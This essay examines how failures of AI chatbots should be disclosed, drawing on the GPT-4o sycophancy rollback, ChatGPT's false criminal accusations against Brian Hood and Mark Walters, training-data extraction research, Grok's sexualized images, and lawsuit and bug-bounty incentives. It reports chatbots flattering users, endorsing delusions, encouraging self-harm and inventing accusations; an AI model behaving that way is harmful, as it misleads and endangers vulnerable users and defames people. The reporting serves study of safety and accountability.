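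Another problem with the analogy is that "fixed" has a less clear meaning for a model than for software. An engineer who repairs a software bug can usually point to the faulty code and show that the attack no longer works. Cattell and colleagues point out that models don't have distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that the remedy may be to retrain the model or even redefine its purpose. Retraining typically makes a bad reply less frequent, but an outsider can only estimate how often it still occurs.

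Suppose the companion app's maker announces a fix, and a researcher reruns the daughter's conversation 500 times without seeing the chatbot encourage self-harm. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 500 clean runs is

$$(1-p)^{500}$$

This is still 5 percent when *p* is about 0.6 percent, so the researcher can't confidently rule out a rate that high. If 10,000 teenagers had conversations like the daughter's every month, the chatbot could still be encouraging 60 of them each month. The test also covers only her conversation, and another teenager would phrase things differently.

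*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much newer models had improved. The researchers gave other models 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had a language model score the replies. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3 percent of its scored replies. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, did so in 15.6 percent. The researchers had chosen the conversations because they went badly, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower, and the scoring model sometimes disagreed with human judges. The comparison still shows a large improvement, though many failures remained.

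Conversation length also mattered. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, which rose to 41.1 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A company that tested its fix on short chats could announce success in good faith, even though the fix might not work for a girl who had been talking to the chatbot for two months.

### Memorized training data

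Some behavioral failures do help attackers. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT recited strangers' contact details and other training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they recovered more than ten thousand memorized passages for about $200. One of them noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely on July 11, and by July 31 the team knew it was producing training data. They told OpenAI a month later, then waited ninety days before publishing.

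The embargo comparison supports that wait. Anyone with the method and a little money could have collected strangers' phone numbers from the model, and those strangers could not have removed their numbers even if warned. But the wait also delayed a warning to organizations planning to train models on private records. Nasr and colleagues advise against doing so for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards, and a hospital that started such a project in September would have wanted to know that sooner.

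The ninety-day embargo also did not keep the behavior completely secret. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that several other researchers had noticed the same odd behavior by early August, and links to a public post about it. Those researchers had not realized that the output was training data, so from then on the embargo mostly hid that fact.

Memorization is easier to prove than most behavioral failures. The team compared ChatGPT's output with about nine terabytes of internet text, and a long exact match is hard to dispute. Checking the fix was harder. ChatGPT refused when 404 Media tried the published method, but a reporter for The Decoder apparently still got it to work on a version of the model in Microsoft's cloud.

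Completely blocking the method would still have left the memorized text in the model. The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes the exploit, which is the particular way of getting the data out, from the vulnerability, which is that the model memorizes text and can depart from its trained behavior. OpenAI could stop the exploit with a simple filter, but someone might later find another.

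Other developers had the same underlying problem. The method worked on no other commercial model the researchers tested, but every model they had studied memorized some of its training data. The researchers sent early drafts to the makers of several downloadable models, who could improve their next release but could not repair the copies people already had.

The problem remained two years later. On September 9, 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they had extracted long passages of copyrighted books from the companies' models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). All but xAI acknowledged the report. After ninety days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic's model was no longer available in its chat app by then, which ended the failure there but didn't show that anyone had fixed it.

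The argument for keeping quiet is weaker when a model reproduces books than when it reveals phone numbers. A person who wants a pirated novel has easier ways to get one, while the novelist may need to know about the copying to decide whether to sue. Whether this kind of failure justifies an embargo therefore depends on what the model has memorized.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the chatbot flattering them. In one that Fortune described, ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged a person who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late Sunday and on Monday began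 restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

It is hard to think of anyone who could have exploited this news. Staying silent to give OpenAI time would have protected nobody, and each extra week the update stayed live would have exposed hundreds of millions of people to it. OpenAI might have acted as quickly on private complaints, since it was also watching its own data that weekend. But its private signals before the release had been misleading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably made the model more agreeable. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before launch and released the update anyway.

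A feedback button is a poor way to detect flattery, because many people enjoy being flattered. Posting the chats let people who weren't being flattered judge them.

The people most at risk may be the least able to recognize the danger. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts of harm sent to a support group. Nearly half came from someone other than the user, mostly relatives and partners. Clinicians found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 of the accounts. Loss of insight, meaning the person could not see that anything was wrong, appeared much more often in accounts by others than in users' own. These accounts are unverified and come from people who chose to report harm, so they can't show how common the problem is or that chatbots caused it. They do suggest that a warning should reach families, and only a public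 warning is likely to do so.

Warnings aimed at users may do less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but it did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. This suggests that publicity alone will not keep users safe, although a banner over one short chat is a weaker intervention than a parent taking away a child's tablet.

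A developer could also warn the affected users directly, since its logs show who they are. Proposals on Georgetown Law's website (2025) would have companies give such warnings, with specific examples. State attorneys general wrote to thirteen AI companies in December 2025 to ask for recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). A private notice would still not reach users' relatives, and a user in the middle of a delusion might dismiss it.

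The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but the version it restored had problems too. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so ChatGPT's messages to him came from earlier versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, by having another model play a troubled user. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, weighted by severity, but GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply.

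Their study also shows why outsiders struggle to verify a fix. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface that researchers normally use as it did in the chat window. A test of GPT-5 in August 2025 found roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good. When the team tested GPT-5 through the programming interface in October, under the same model name, good behavior far outweighed bad. A researcher who reported the August behavior and checked again in October might have concluded that the report had worked or that the original finding was wrong, and would have had no way to tell which was true.

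Other companies' models also flattered users. Moore and colleagues found delusion-linked behavior in every model family they tested, so publicity about ChatGPT was useful to users and engineers of competing models.

### False statements about named people

In 2023, people in the Australian shire of Hepburn told their mayor, Brian Hood, that ChatGPT was saying he had been convicted in a bribery scandal. Hood was in fact the whistleblower who reported the bribery.

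An attacker gains very little from learning that a chatbot gets a man's history wrong. An enemy could pass on the false answer, but could just as easily invent an accusation. People who might believe the answer, such as an employer or a neighbor, need a warning, but nobody knows who they are. A news story might reach some of them, but it would also spread the accusation to many people who had never asked the chatbot about him. Silence can therefore protect the victim's reputation, so whether to stay quiet is more the victim's decision than the developer's. Hood chose to go public and threaten a defamation suit.

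Such failures are awkward to report because a chatbot may falsely accuse someone of a crime in one answer and get the facts right in the next, and a developer could count one false sentence as part of its normal error rate. It would be more reasonable to treat such an accusation as unacceptable even once. Another developer's model may have learned from the same web pages and make the same error, or a different one, so the victim has to check each chatbot separately.

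By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write the name Brian Hood. Anyone could verify that this filter kept the name from appearing. But it blocked true statements as well as false ones, about every Brian Hood, and did not remove whatever the model had learned about the mayor.

### Illegal sexual images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. They made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

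News of this failure helps abusers because it tells them which tool to use, and they needed only a photograph and a few words. That is a reason to keep a newly discovered failure of this kind quiet for the few hours a company might need to switch the feature off, but not for ninety days. A company can disable image editing long before it has trained a model to refuse reliably, and there are new victims every day it waits. In Grok's case the failure soon became public anyway, because users were posting the results on X. Parents and schools needed to know so that they could take children's photographs down and recognize what had happened to a child.

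An embargo also depends on the developer seeing the behavior as a flaw. *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026) covers suits by two state attorneys general against several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images. If the states are right about that mode, a private report about sexualized images of adults would have told xAI, the company behind Grok, about something it had designed. A report about sexualized images of children could still have told xAI about a flaw, since it has said that it prohibits them.

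xAI announced new limits in January 2026. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. A Ukrainian summary of the WIRED investigation behind that news, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), adds that Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence yet that the limits worked. Reporters could check this for images of adult celebrities. Outsiders can't safely run the same check for images of children, because making or keeping such images is a crime, so the public has to rely on the company or the authorities.

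Other developers' products differed more here than they did with flattery. InternetUA reports that ChatGPT and Claude immediately blocked similar requests. That suggests much of Grok's behavior resulted from xAI's choices, and a company can reverse a choice faster than it can solve a research problem.

### Warning people without passing on the method

A finder can often publish what a system does without explaining how to make it do that. With the GPT-4o update, users needed to know only that the chatbot was flattering them. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the prompts and dangerous outputs confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Even a general description can be risky if it comes too early. In the PHP leak, attackers began probing within hours, before anyone had officially published the details.

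The mother's warning contains no method that an attacker could use. On the day she writes to the company, she can also tell other parents that the app's chatbot encouraged a child to hurt herself. She might still hold back the transcript, which contains things her daughter told nobody else. The girl's privacy is the best reason for silence in this case, and it will still matter after the company has fixed the chatbot.

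## Does the prospect of a lawsuit stop injured people from telling the developer?

A lawyer might ask the mother to wait before writing to the company. Once the company knows about the failure, it can change the chatbot, and she may later have to prove how the old version behaved. If lawyers often give this advice and clients follow it, the prospect of a lawsuit holds back reports that could protect other children.

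### What telling the company does to a claim

Telling the company helps a legal claim mainly by giving it notice of the problem. Notice matters most to people who are still being harmed, such as a man whom a chatbot keeps accusing of crimes, but it would add little to the mother's case.

The main danger is a silent change. Her transcript would still prove what the chatbot wrote to her daughter, but an expert could no longer rerun the conversation hundreds of times to show that the chatbot treats other teenagers the same way. The company could then call the daughter's chats a freak result. The mother might not be able to point to the repair as proof, either. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. (California's courts have allowed it in strict product liability cases since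 1974.)

If an injured person reports the failure early, the company's lawyers also learn of her claim months sooner than they otherwise would. Reporting can weaken her bargaining position too, because a company may pay more to settle a claim over a failure that it hasn't fixed and that could lead to more lawsuits.

To compare the two choices, let *A* be the damages she would receive if she won. Her chance of winning is *p* while experts can still reproduce the behavior and *r* once they can't. If she reports first, the company changes the chatbot before anyone has tested it with probability *s*. Notice adds *G* to her expected damages, and the early warning costs her *b* in bargaining power. Staying quiet until she files is worth

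$$pA$$

and telling the company first is worth

$$\big[(1-s)\,p + s\,r\big]A + G - b$$

If she cared only about money, she would tell first when

$$G - b > s\,(p - r)\,A$$

The right side is the value of the evidence she risks losing. If someone has saved enough of the chatbot's conversations to show how it behaved before the change, *r* equals *p*, so the right side is zero.

| Invented figures, for a $1 million claim | Quiet until filing | Tell first, no logs saved | Tell first, logs saved |
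| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the company changes the chatbot before testing | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of winning if it doesn't | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of winning if it does | – | 20% | 50% |
| Expected damages | $500,000 | $320,000 | $500,000 |
| Gain from notice | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss of bargaining power | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected recovery | $500,000 | $330,000 | $510,000 |

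Without saved logs, reporting first costs her $170,000. Some parents would give that up to protect other children, but a parent with treatment bills might not be able to. With saved logs, reporting first leaves her $10,000 better off, so she no longer has to choose between her own interest and the other children's.

The first column also overstates the value of staying quiet, because companies often change their models for their own reasons. If there were a 40 percent chance that the chatbot would change before her lawyer's experts tested it, even if she told nobody, staying quiet would be worth $380,000 and its advantage would shrink to $50,000.

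If she stays silent, she may also lose evidence, because a company that doesn't expect a lawsuit may go on deleting old chats. Her best course is probably to export her daughter's chats, have an expert record a few hundred test conversations, and then send one letter that reports the failure and demands that the company keep its logs. That might delay her report by a week or two, whereas waiting until she was ready to sue might delay it by a year or more.

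### The New York Times and its examples

The New York Times had far more money and legal help than the mother when it faced a similar choice. According to CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn’t the whole story* (2024), the newspaper's parent company said it had approached OpenAI in 2023 to seek an "amicable solution" to its concerns. The two sides discussed a partnership, but the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. Its complaint included Exhibit J, a collection of outputs in which OpenAI's model recited Times articles almost word for word.

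OpenAI (2024) replied in a blog post on January 8. It wrote that it had learned of the suit by reading the Times. It said that during their talks the Times had mentioned seeing recited articles but "repeatedly refused to share any examples", even though OpenAI had promised to investigate and fix any problem. To show that it took such reports seriously, OpenAI pointed out that in July 2023 it had taken down a ChatGPT feature as soon as it learned that the feature could reproduce live web content in unintended ways.

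The Times's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, answered that OpenAI had conceded in the post that it used the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT. He said this was not fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The statement quoted in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024) does not address the charge that the Times withheld examples, so that charge rests on the word of OpenAI, which the Times was suing.

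If OpenAI's account is right, the refusal made financial sense, since the Times wanted payment rather than a filter. The fear of a silent change was also reasonable. CJR noted that by the second week of January 2024, some analysts and users were saying the recitations had become difficult or impossible to reproduce. By then, the Times already had its examples in a court filing.

A complaint without examples may still have had some effect. In a July 2026 brief, the Times and the other newspapers and publishers suing OpenAI allege that it ran tests in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times sent a letter about the use of its articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Redactions hide what the tests measured and found. But the publishers also allege that OpenAI had its own tools for finding recited text. If so, it did not need the Times's examples to start looking.

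#### How the Times made the examples

OpenAI disputed the examples in a February 2024 motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). It said that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts". It also said the results depended on a bug that it had committed to fixing. The Times replied that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to get the products to output the text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

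OpenAI then asked the court to make the Times hand over its failed attempts. A lawyer for the Times said the paper would not rely on them, because the case was about how the average user uses ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang denied the request (Courthouse News' *Newspaper publishers hash out discovery with OpenAI, Microsoft in copyright suit*). In March 2026, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026)).

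If the Times had sent OpenAI its prompts in 2023, the two sides might have settled this point while the same model was still running. The prompts would also have helped OpenAI prepare its defense. Anyone in the mother's position can expect the same questions, and it would help to have a record of every test conversation, including those in which the chatbot behaved well. A report that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 40 of 500 conversations is harder to dismiss than 40 alarming transcripts with no record of how many conversations were run.

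#### The fight over the logs

ChatGPT's logs are the best evidence of what ordinary users see. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce about 20 million anonymized chats, which she considered relevant to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence (The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026).

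Preserving the logs had been harder. The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 demanding that it keep ChatGPT's outputs. A year later the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to do so. In May 2025, more than sixteen months after the Times sued, the court issued the order described earlier. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats in the meantime. They also say it kept deleting chats after the order and so had to replace about 5 percent of those chosen for the sample. They have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

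In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter that blocks recitation of protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). These logs can show how ChatGPT behaved before the filter. Testing it today would reveal little about that. In the model above, the logs bring *r* back toward *p*.

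Logs can also hurt a plaintiff's case. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates. The publishers say that OpenAI's deletions and substitutions skewed the sample. If the rate is accurate, Exhibit J proves that the model could recite articles but is weak evidence of how often it did so for ordinary users.

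If the publishers did stay silent early on, that may also have weakened their case. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that they had an implied license, meaning permission inferred from how the publishers behaved. The publishers answer that copyright owners don't have to opt out, and that they objected anyway, through their terms of use, by blocking the companies' web crawlers and by suing (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). A detailed private complaint would have made it easier to prove that they objected.

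By early November 2026 the court had not ruled on either side's request for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Their motion covers only training, so a ruling on it might not settle how the Times produced its examples. In its timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI stresses that the court has dismissed several of the newspaper's claims.

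The Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies by July, including a separate case against Perplexity. A family could not afford two years of argument over logs. The mother would need a contingency-fee lawyer, or would have to share the work with other families, as the plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases do. For most people, the only preserved logs are the ones they saved themselves.

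### What the Firestone lawyers knew

If the Times kept its examples to itself, that mainly hurt other publishers and perhaps OpenAI, whereas strangers can die when a lawyer keeps quiet about a physical danger.

In June 2001 the New York Times reporter Keith Bradsher wrote that a group of injury lawyers and a leading traffic-safety consultant had noticed by 1996 that Firestone ATX tires were failing on Ford Explorers, and that the vehicles often rolled over. He reported that they did not tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for four years because they feared compromising their lawsuits. If the agency investigated and found no defect, the companies could use that finding in court. By the time of his article, regulators had linked the tires to 203 deaths in the United States, most of them after 1996.

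Safety consultants who had worked on the cases rejected this account and blamed the companies and a slow regulator. Other events support part of their defense. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, emailed the agency about 21 failures of the tires. The agency did not open an investigation until May 2000, three months after a Houston television station, KHOU, broadcast a report on the crashes and other drivers began to come forward. Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tires that August.

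So a report from the lawyers in 1996 might have achieved nothing, but the agency would have had two independent warnings by 1998 instead of one. The lawyers' doubts about the regulator explain why they didn't write to it. They don't explain why the lawyers didn't warn drivers through the press, which worked within six months when KHOU did it.

The Firestone lawyers feared that a poor investigation would lower their chance of winning. They weren't worried about a silent change, since a shredded tire can't be altered to hide the failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator had a 30 percent chance of clearing the tire, and that this would cut a client's chance of winning $1 million from 50 percent to 25. Reporting would then reduce that client's expected damages by $75,000. A lawyer with one such client might accept that if the client agreed, but with forty such clients the expected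 loss would total $3 million. The incentive to stay quiet therefore grows with the number of cases, and so does the value of what the lawyer knows, because only someone with many cases can see the pattern.

Some law firms now advertise for people harmed by chatbots and collect their transcripts, so the firms may see a pattern before the developer or a regulator does. Once a firm files a complaint, anyone can read about it, but in the months between its first client and its first filing, the firm may keep what it knows to itself, as the Firestone lawyers did.

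Even a lawyer who wants to warn the public usually needs the client's permission. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but don't require them to. California's rule allows this only to prevent a crime that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and a chatbot company's carelessness usually isn't a crime. The mother can give that permission in writing on the day she hires her lawyer, by saying that he may report the failure to the companies and to regulators.

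Congress responded to the Firestone deaths with the TREAD Act of 2000, which requires manufacturers to tell the regulator about claims of death and injury. The law doesn't change the lawyers' incentives, but it makes the company report the information once it receives a claim. In 2016 the regulator also advised courts and lawyers to write an exception into secrecy orders and settlements so that people could still share safety information with it. If chatbot companies had been under a similar duty to report claims, they would have had to tell a regulator about the first families' claims, whatever the families' lawyers advised.

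### How common this is with AI

No study measures how often people with claims against AI companies withhold reports from the developer. The Firestone and Times cases show that withholding a report can be rational, and Bradsher's account suggests that experienced lawyers have done it, but these sources don't show how common it is.

The complaints that families have filed don't show how often the prospect of a lawsuit keeps injured people from telling the developer. Plaintiffs who told the company first have good reason to say so, because it helps to prove notice, while those who deliberately kept quiet have no reason to mention it. Paul Hebert says in his suit over psychological harm that he told the company first, and the plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* also did so before suing. A researcher could estimate this better by comparing the dates on which plaintiffs hired their lawyers with the reports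 in the developers' inboxes, but the hiring dates are confidential and the developers haven't published the reports.

Studies of other injuries suggest that most injured people never consider suing, so the prospect of a lawsuit probably doesn't explain most failures to tell the developer. A 1991 RAND study found that about one in ten people injured in accidents in the United States tried to collect compensation from whoever was responsible. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, from the same period, fewer than 2 percent of hospital patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. People harmed by a chatbot may be even less likely to consider suing, since some don't realize that the chatbot played a part.

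In a hypothetical group of a hundred families whose children a chatbot has harmed, ten consult lawyers, who tell eight of them to say nothing to the company. Of the other ninety, nine write to the company on their own and 81 say nothing for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as shame or not being able to find an address. If lawyers stopped advising silence, the company would receive at most eight more reports. A visible reporting button that persuaded one in five of the 81 would bring in about sixteen.

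These numbers are invented, and the eight reports may be more useful than the sixteen, because families who see lawyers tend to have the most serious injuries and their lawyers make them keep good records. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer should make sure ordinary parents can reach it before it complains about withheld evidence.

### Laws that reward telling first

Legislatures have sometimes encouraged plaintiffs to report privately before suing by penalizing those who don't. The oldest rules of this kind are in defamation law, and a court has already applied one in a case about a chatbot.

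In May 2023 Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented a legal complaint that accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from the group. Riehl soon found out that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI the next month, without first asking the company for a correction.

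The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl knew, and that Walters had proved neither fault nor harm. She added that he could not have recovered punitive damages because he had not first requested a retraction, as Georgia law requires. *Walters v. OpenAI* is a weak example of a notice rule deciding a case, since the claim would have failed even if he had requested a retraction. But it shows that a court will apply a rule written for newspapers to a chatbot's developer.

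Texas goes further with a 2013 law that allows a defamation suit only if the person has asked for a correction or received one. Anyone who waits more than 90 days after learning of the statement to ask for a correction loses any claim to punitive damages. Most of Australia also requires a formal "concerns notice" before a defamation suit. Brian Hood, the mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a criminal, sent OpenAI one in March 2023, giving it 28 days to correct the error, and he never sued.

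California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers deceptive sales practices. At least thirty days before suing for damages, a consumer must send the company a letter by certified or registered mail that identifies the violation and demands a remedy. If the company provides an appropriate correction within that time, or agrees to provide one within a reasonable time, the consumer can't sue for damages under the Act. A consumer can sue immediately if the suit seeks only a court order to stop the practice, and can add a claim for damages later.

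The Y2K Act, which Congress passed in 1999, is closer to coordinated disclosure. Many people expected computers to fail when the year changed to 2000, and software makers were afraid of a flood of lawsuits. Under the Act:

1. The plaintiff sent the company a notice describing the defect, the loss and the remedy sought.
2. The company had 30 days to say what it would do. The plaintiff could not use this answer in court to prove that the company was liable.
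3. If the company proposed a repair, it had another 60 days to complete it.
4. The deadline for suing stopped running in the meantime.
5. If the company didn't answer, the plaintiff could sue as soon as the 30 days had passed.

That adds up to the same ninety days that Project Zero gives software vendors. Most of the expected failures didn't happen, so nobody knows how the system would have worked if they had. Congress also exempted claims for personal injury and wrongful death, the kinds of claims families are now bringing against chatbot companies.

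Under California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about toxic chemicals, a private group must notify both the company and public prosecutors sixty days before suing to enforce the law. The attorney general posts the notices online, so the public learns of the alleged danger before any lawsuit begins. The law has drawn complaints because a small number of law firms send thousands of notices a year and collect fees from companies that settle.

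| Rule | Who receives the notice | Wait before suing | Result of skipping it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia's libel law | The publisher | 7 days | No punitive damages |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | The company | 30 days, except for court orders | No damages under the Act until the consumer gives notice |
| Y2K Act | The company | 30 days, and up to 60 more for a repair | The company can have the case paused |
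| Proposition 65 | The company and public prosecutors | 60 days | The private suit can't proceed |

### Whether such a rule would suit AI

A notice rule works best when the recipient can undo the harm. A store can refund a customer, and a newspaper can print a correction for the same readers who saw the error. But a developer can't find everyone who asked a chatbot about Walters, and a corrected model may accuse him again after the next update. Nor can a developer undo the harm to the mother's daughter. Notice could still protect other children, but the rules on consumer sales and libel were not written to prevent harm to other people.

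It could also make the plaintiff's position worse. A rule that forces her to report first, and does nothing else, moves her from the first column of the table above to the second and costs her $170,000. Taking away punitive damages if she stays quiet might not persuade her to report. If they made up $60,000 of her expected recovery, she would still do better by staying quiet. Requiring the company to save the relevant logs and a working copy of the model when it receives her notice would put her in the third column, where she has no financial reason to wait. Requiring preservation therefore encourages early reports more than penalizing silence does.

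Storing logs costs money and intrudes on privacy, as OpenAI has argued throughout the Times case. A duty to keep one user's chats and the version of the model that produced them would be much narrower than the order to keep everyone's chats. That duty wouldn't have satisfied the Times, which needed to know what millions of other people saw, but a random sample of anonymized chats from the same weeks might have.

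A compulsory notice rule is most likely to harm people without lawyers. William Greenman, a Californian hurt in 1957 when a piece of wood flew out of his power tool, waited about ten months to write to the manufacturer, which argued that he had lost his claim by waiting. In 1963 the California Supreme Court disagreed. It called the notice requirement "a booby-trap for the unwary" in injury cases, because it wouldn't occur to an injured person to notify a company he had never dealt with.

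The mother could have the same problem. She knows the name of the app but may not know who built the model behind it. Someone experiencing a delusion is even less able to send a certified letter that names the right company and the right violation. A large publisher could easily comply. If a legislature wanted a notice rule for AI, it could exempt people who have suffered physical or psychiatric injury, as the Y2K Act exempted personal injury claims. Or it could count any message that describes the problem as notice, and require the company that receives it to forward it to the developer.

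If notice goes only to the company, the company can also use the waiting period to offer money in exchange for silence before anyone else has heard of the failure. Copying the notice to the state attorney general, as Proposition 65 requires, would make that harder. Under such a rule, the first lawyer to send a notice in the Firestone cases would have alerted officials to the tires in 1996, without having to choose between informing them and serving the client.

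When a failure could kill someone, even thirty days is a long time to wait before going to court. California's consumer law sensibly lets people immediately ask a court to stop the practice and makes them wait only to seek damages. Under a rule like that, the mother could report the chatbot today, ask a judge tomorrow to keep it away from children, and seek damages later.

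## Do researchers gain or lose by reporting privately?

Suppose a researcher runs 500 conversations like the daughter's on the companion app, and the chatbot encourages self-harm in 40 of them. He has no injured child and no claim against the company, so reporting the results to it privately wouldn't weaken a lawsuit. He still has reasons to hesitate. He spent weeks on the tests and would like someone to pay for them, he needs publications to get his next job, and he probably broke the app's terms of service by testing it.

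A company can promise researchers money, credit and legal protection before they report anything, as long as they follow its rules. Bug bounties do this fairly well for security flaws, but most offer much less for reports that a chatbot says harmful things.

### How a bug bounty works

A company can run a bounty itself or hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. A report usually goes through these steps:

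1. The company publishes a scope, which lists the products and the kinds of flaw it will pay for.
2. A researcher finds a flaw and submits instructions for reproducing it.
3. Staff triage the report, which means checking that the flaw is real, within scope and new. Companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw.
4. The company grades the flaw's severity, based on how much damage it could do and how easily.
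5. The company pays according to the grade, and often according to the quality of the report.
6. The company fixes the flaw, and the researcher may publish if the program's terms allow it.

The severity grade largely determines the payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $30,000 for a high-quality report of a critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code, and $10,000 for a poor report of it. If Microsoft grades the same flaw as moderate, the researcher gets at most $5,000, and if it grades the flaw as low, the researcher gets nothing.

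Most reports to Meta's bug bounty program earn nothing. According to *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), Meta received nearly 10,000 reports that year and paid for nearly 600, a total of more than $2.3 million. That is about $3,800 per award, or $230 per report. A careful researcher would earn more than the per-report average, since many reports are worthless, but can't know beforehand whether Meta will pay.

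This is a cheap way for the company to find flaws, because researchers aren't paid for searches that fail. The company also gets time to make repairs, since most programs require researchers to wait before they publish. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google buys "bugs, not silence", and that it asks for reasonable notice but doesn't control what researchers disclose.

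### What AI companies pay for

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found that 36 percent had no public channel for reports, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, as did one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations, or made-up facts. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output and twelve excluded them. Most of the 320 recorded incidents they examined at these companies concerned harmful content, which the policies often exclude.

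Brown and Jaycox give Google's three reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and a model may have infinitely many. These reasons make sense when the user is the attacker, but they don't fit the companion chatbot, which harmed the girl in her own session without any attack.

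Brown and Jaycox also describe trouble reproducing reports. If a failure happens once in a hundred conversations, an employee who tries twenty times has only an 18 percent chance of seeing it:

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

The company would need about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate. The companion chatbot fails in 8 percent of the researcher's conversations, so twenty tries would reveal the problem about four times in five.

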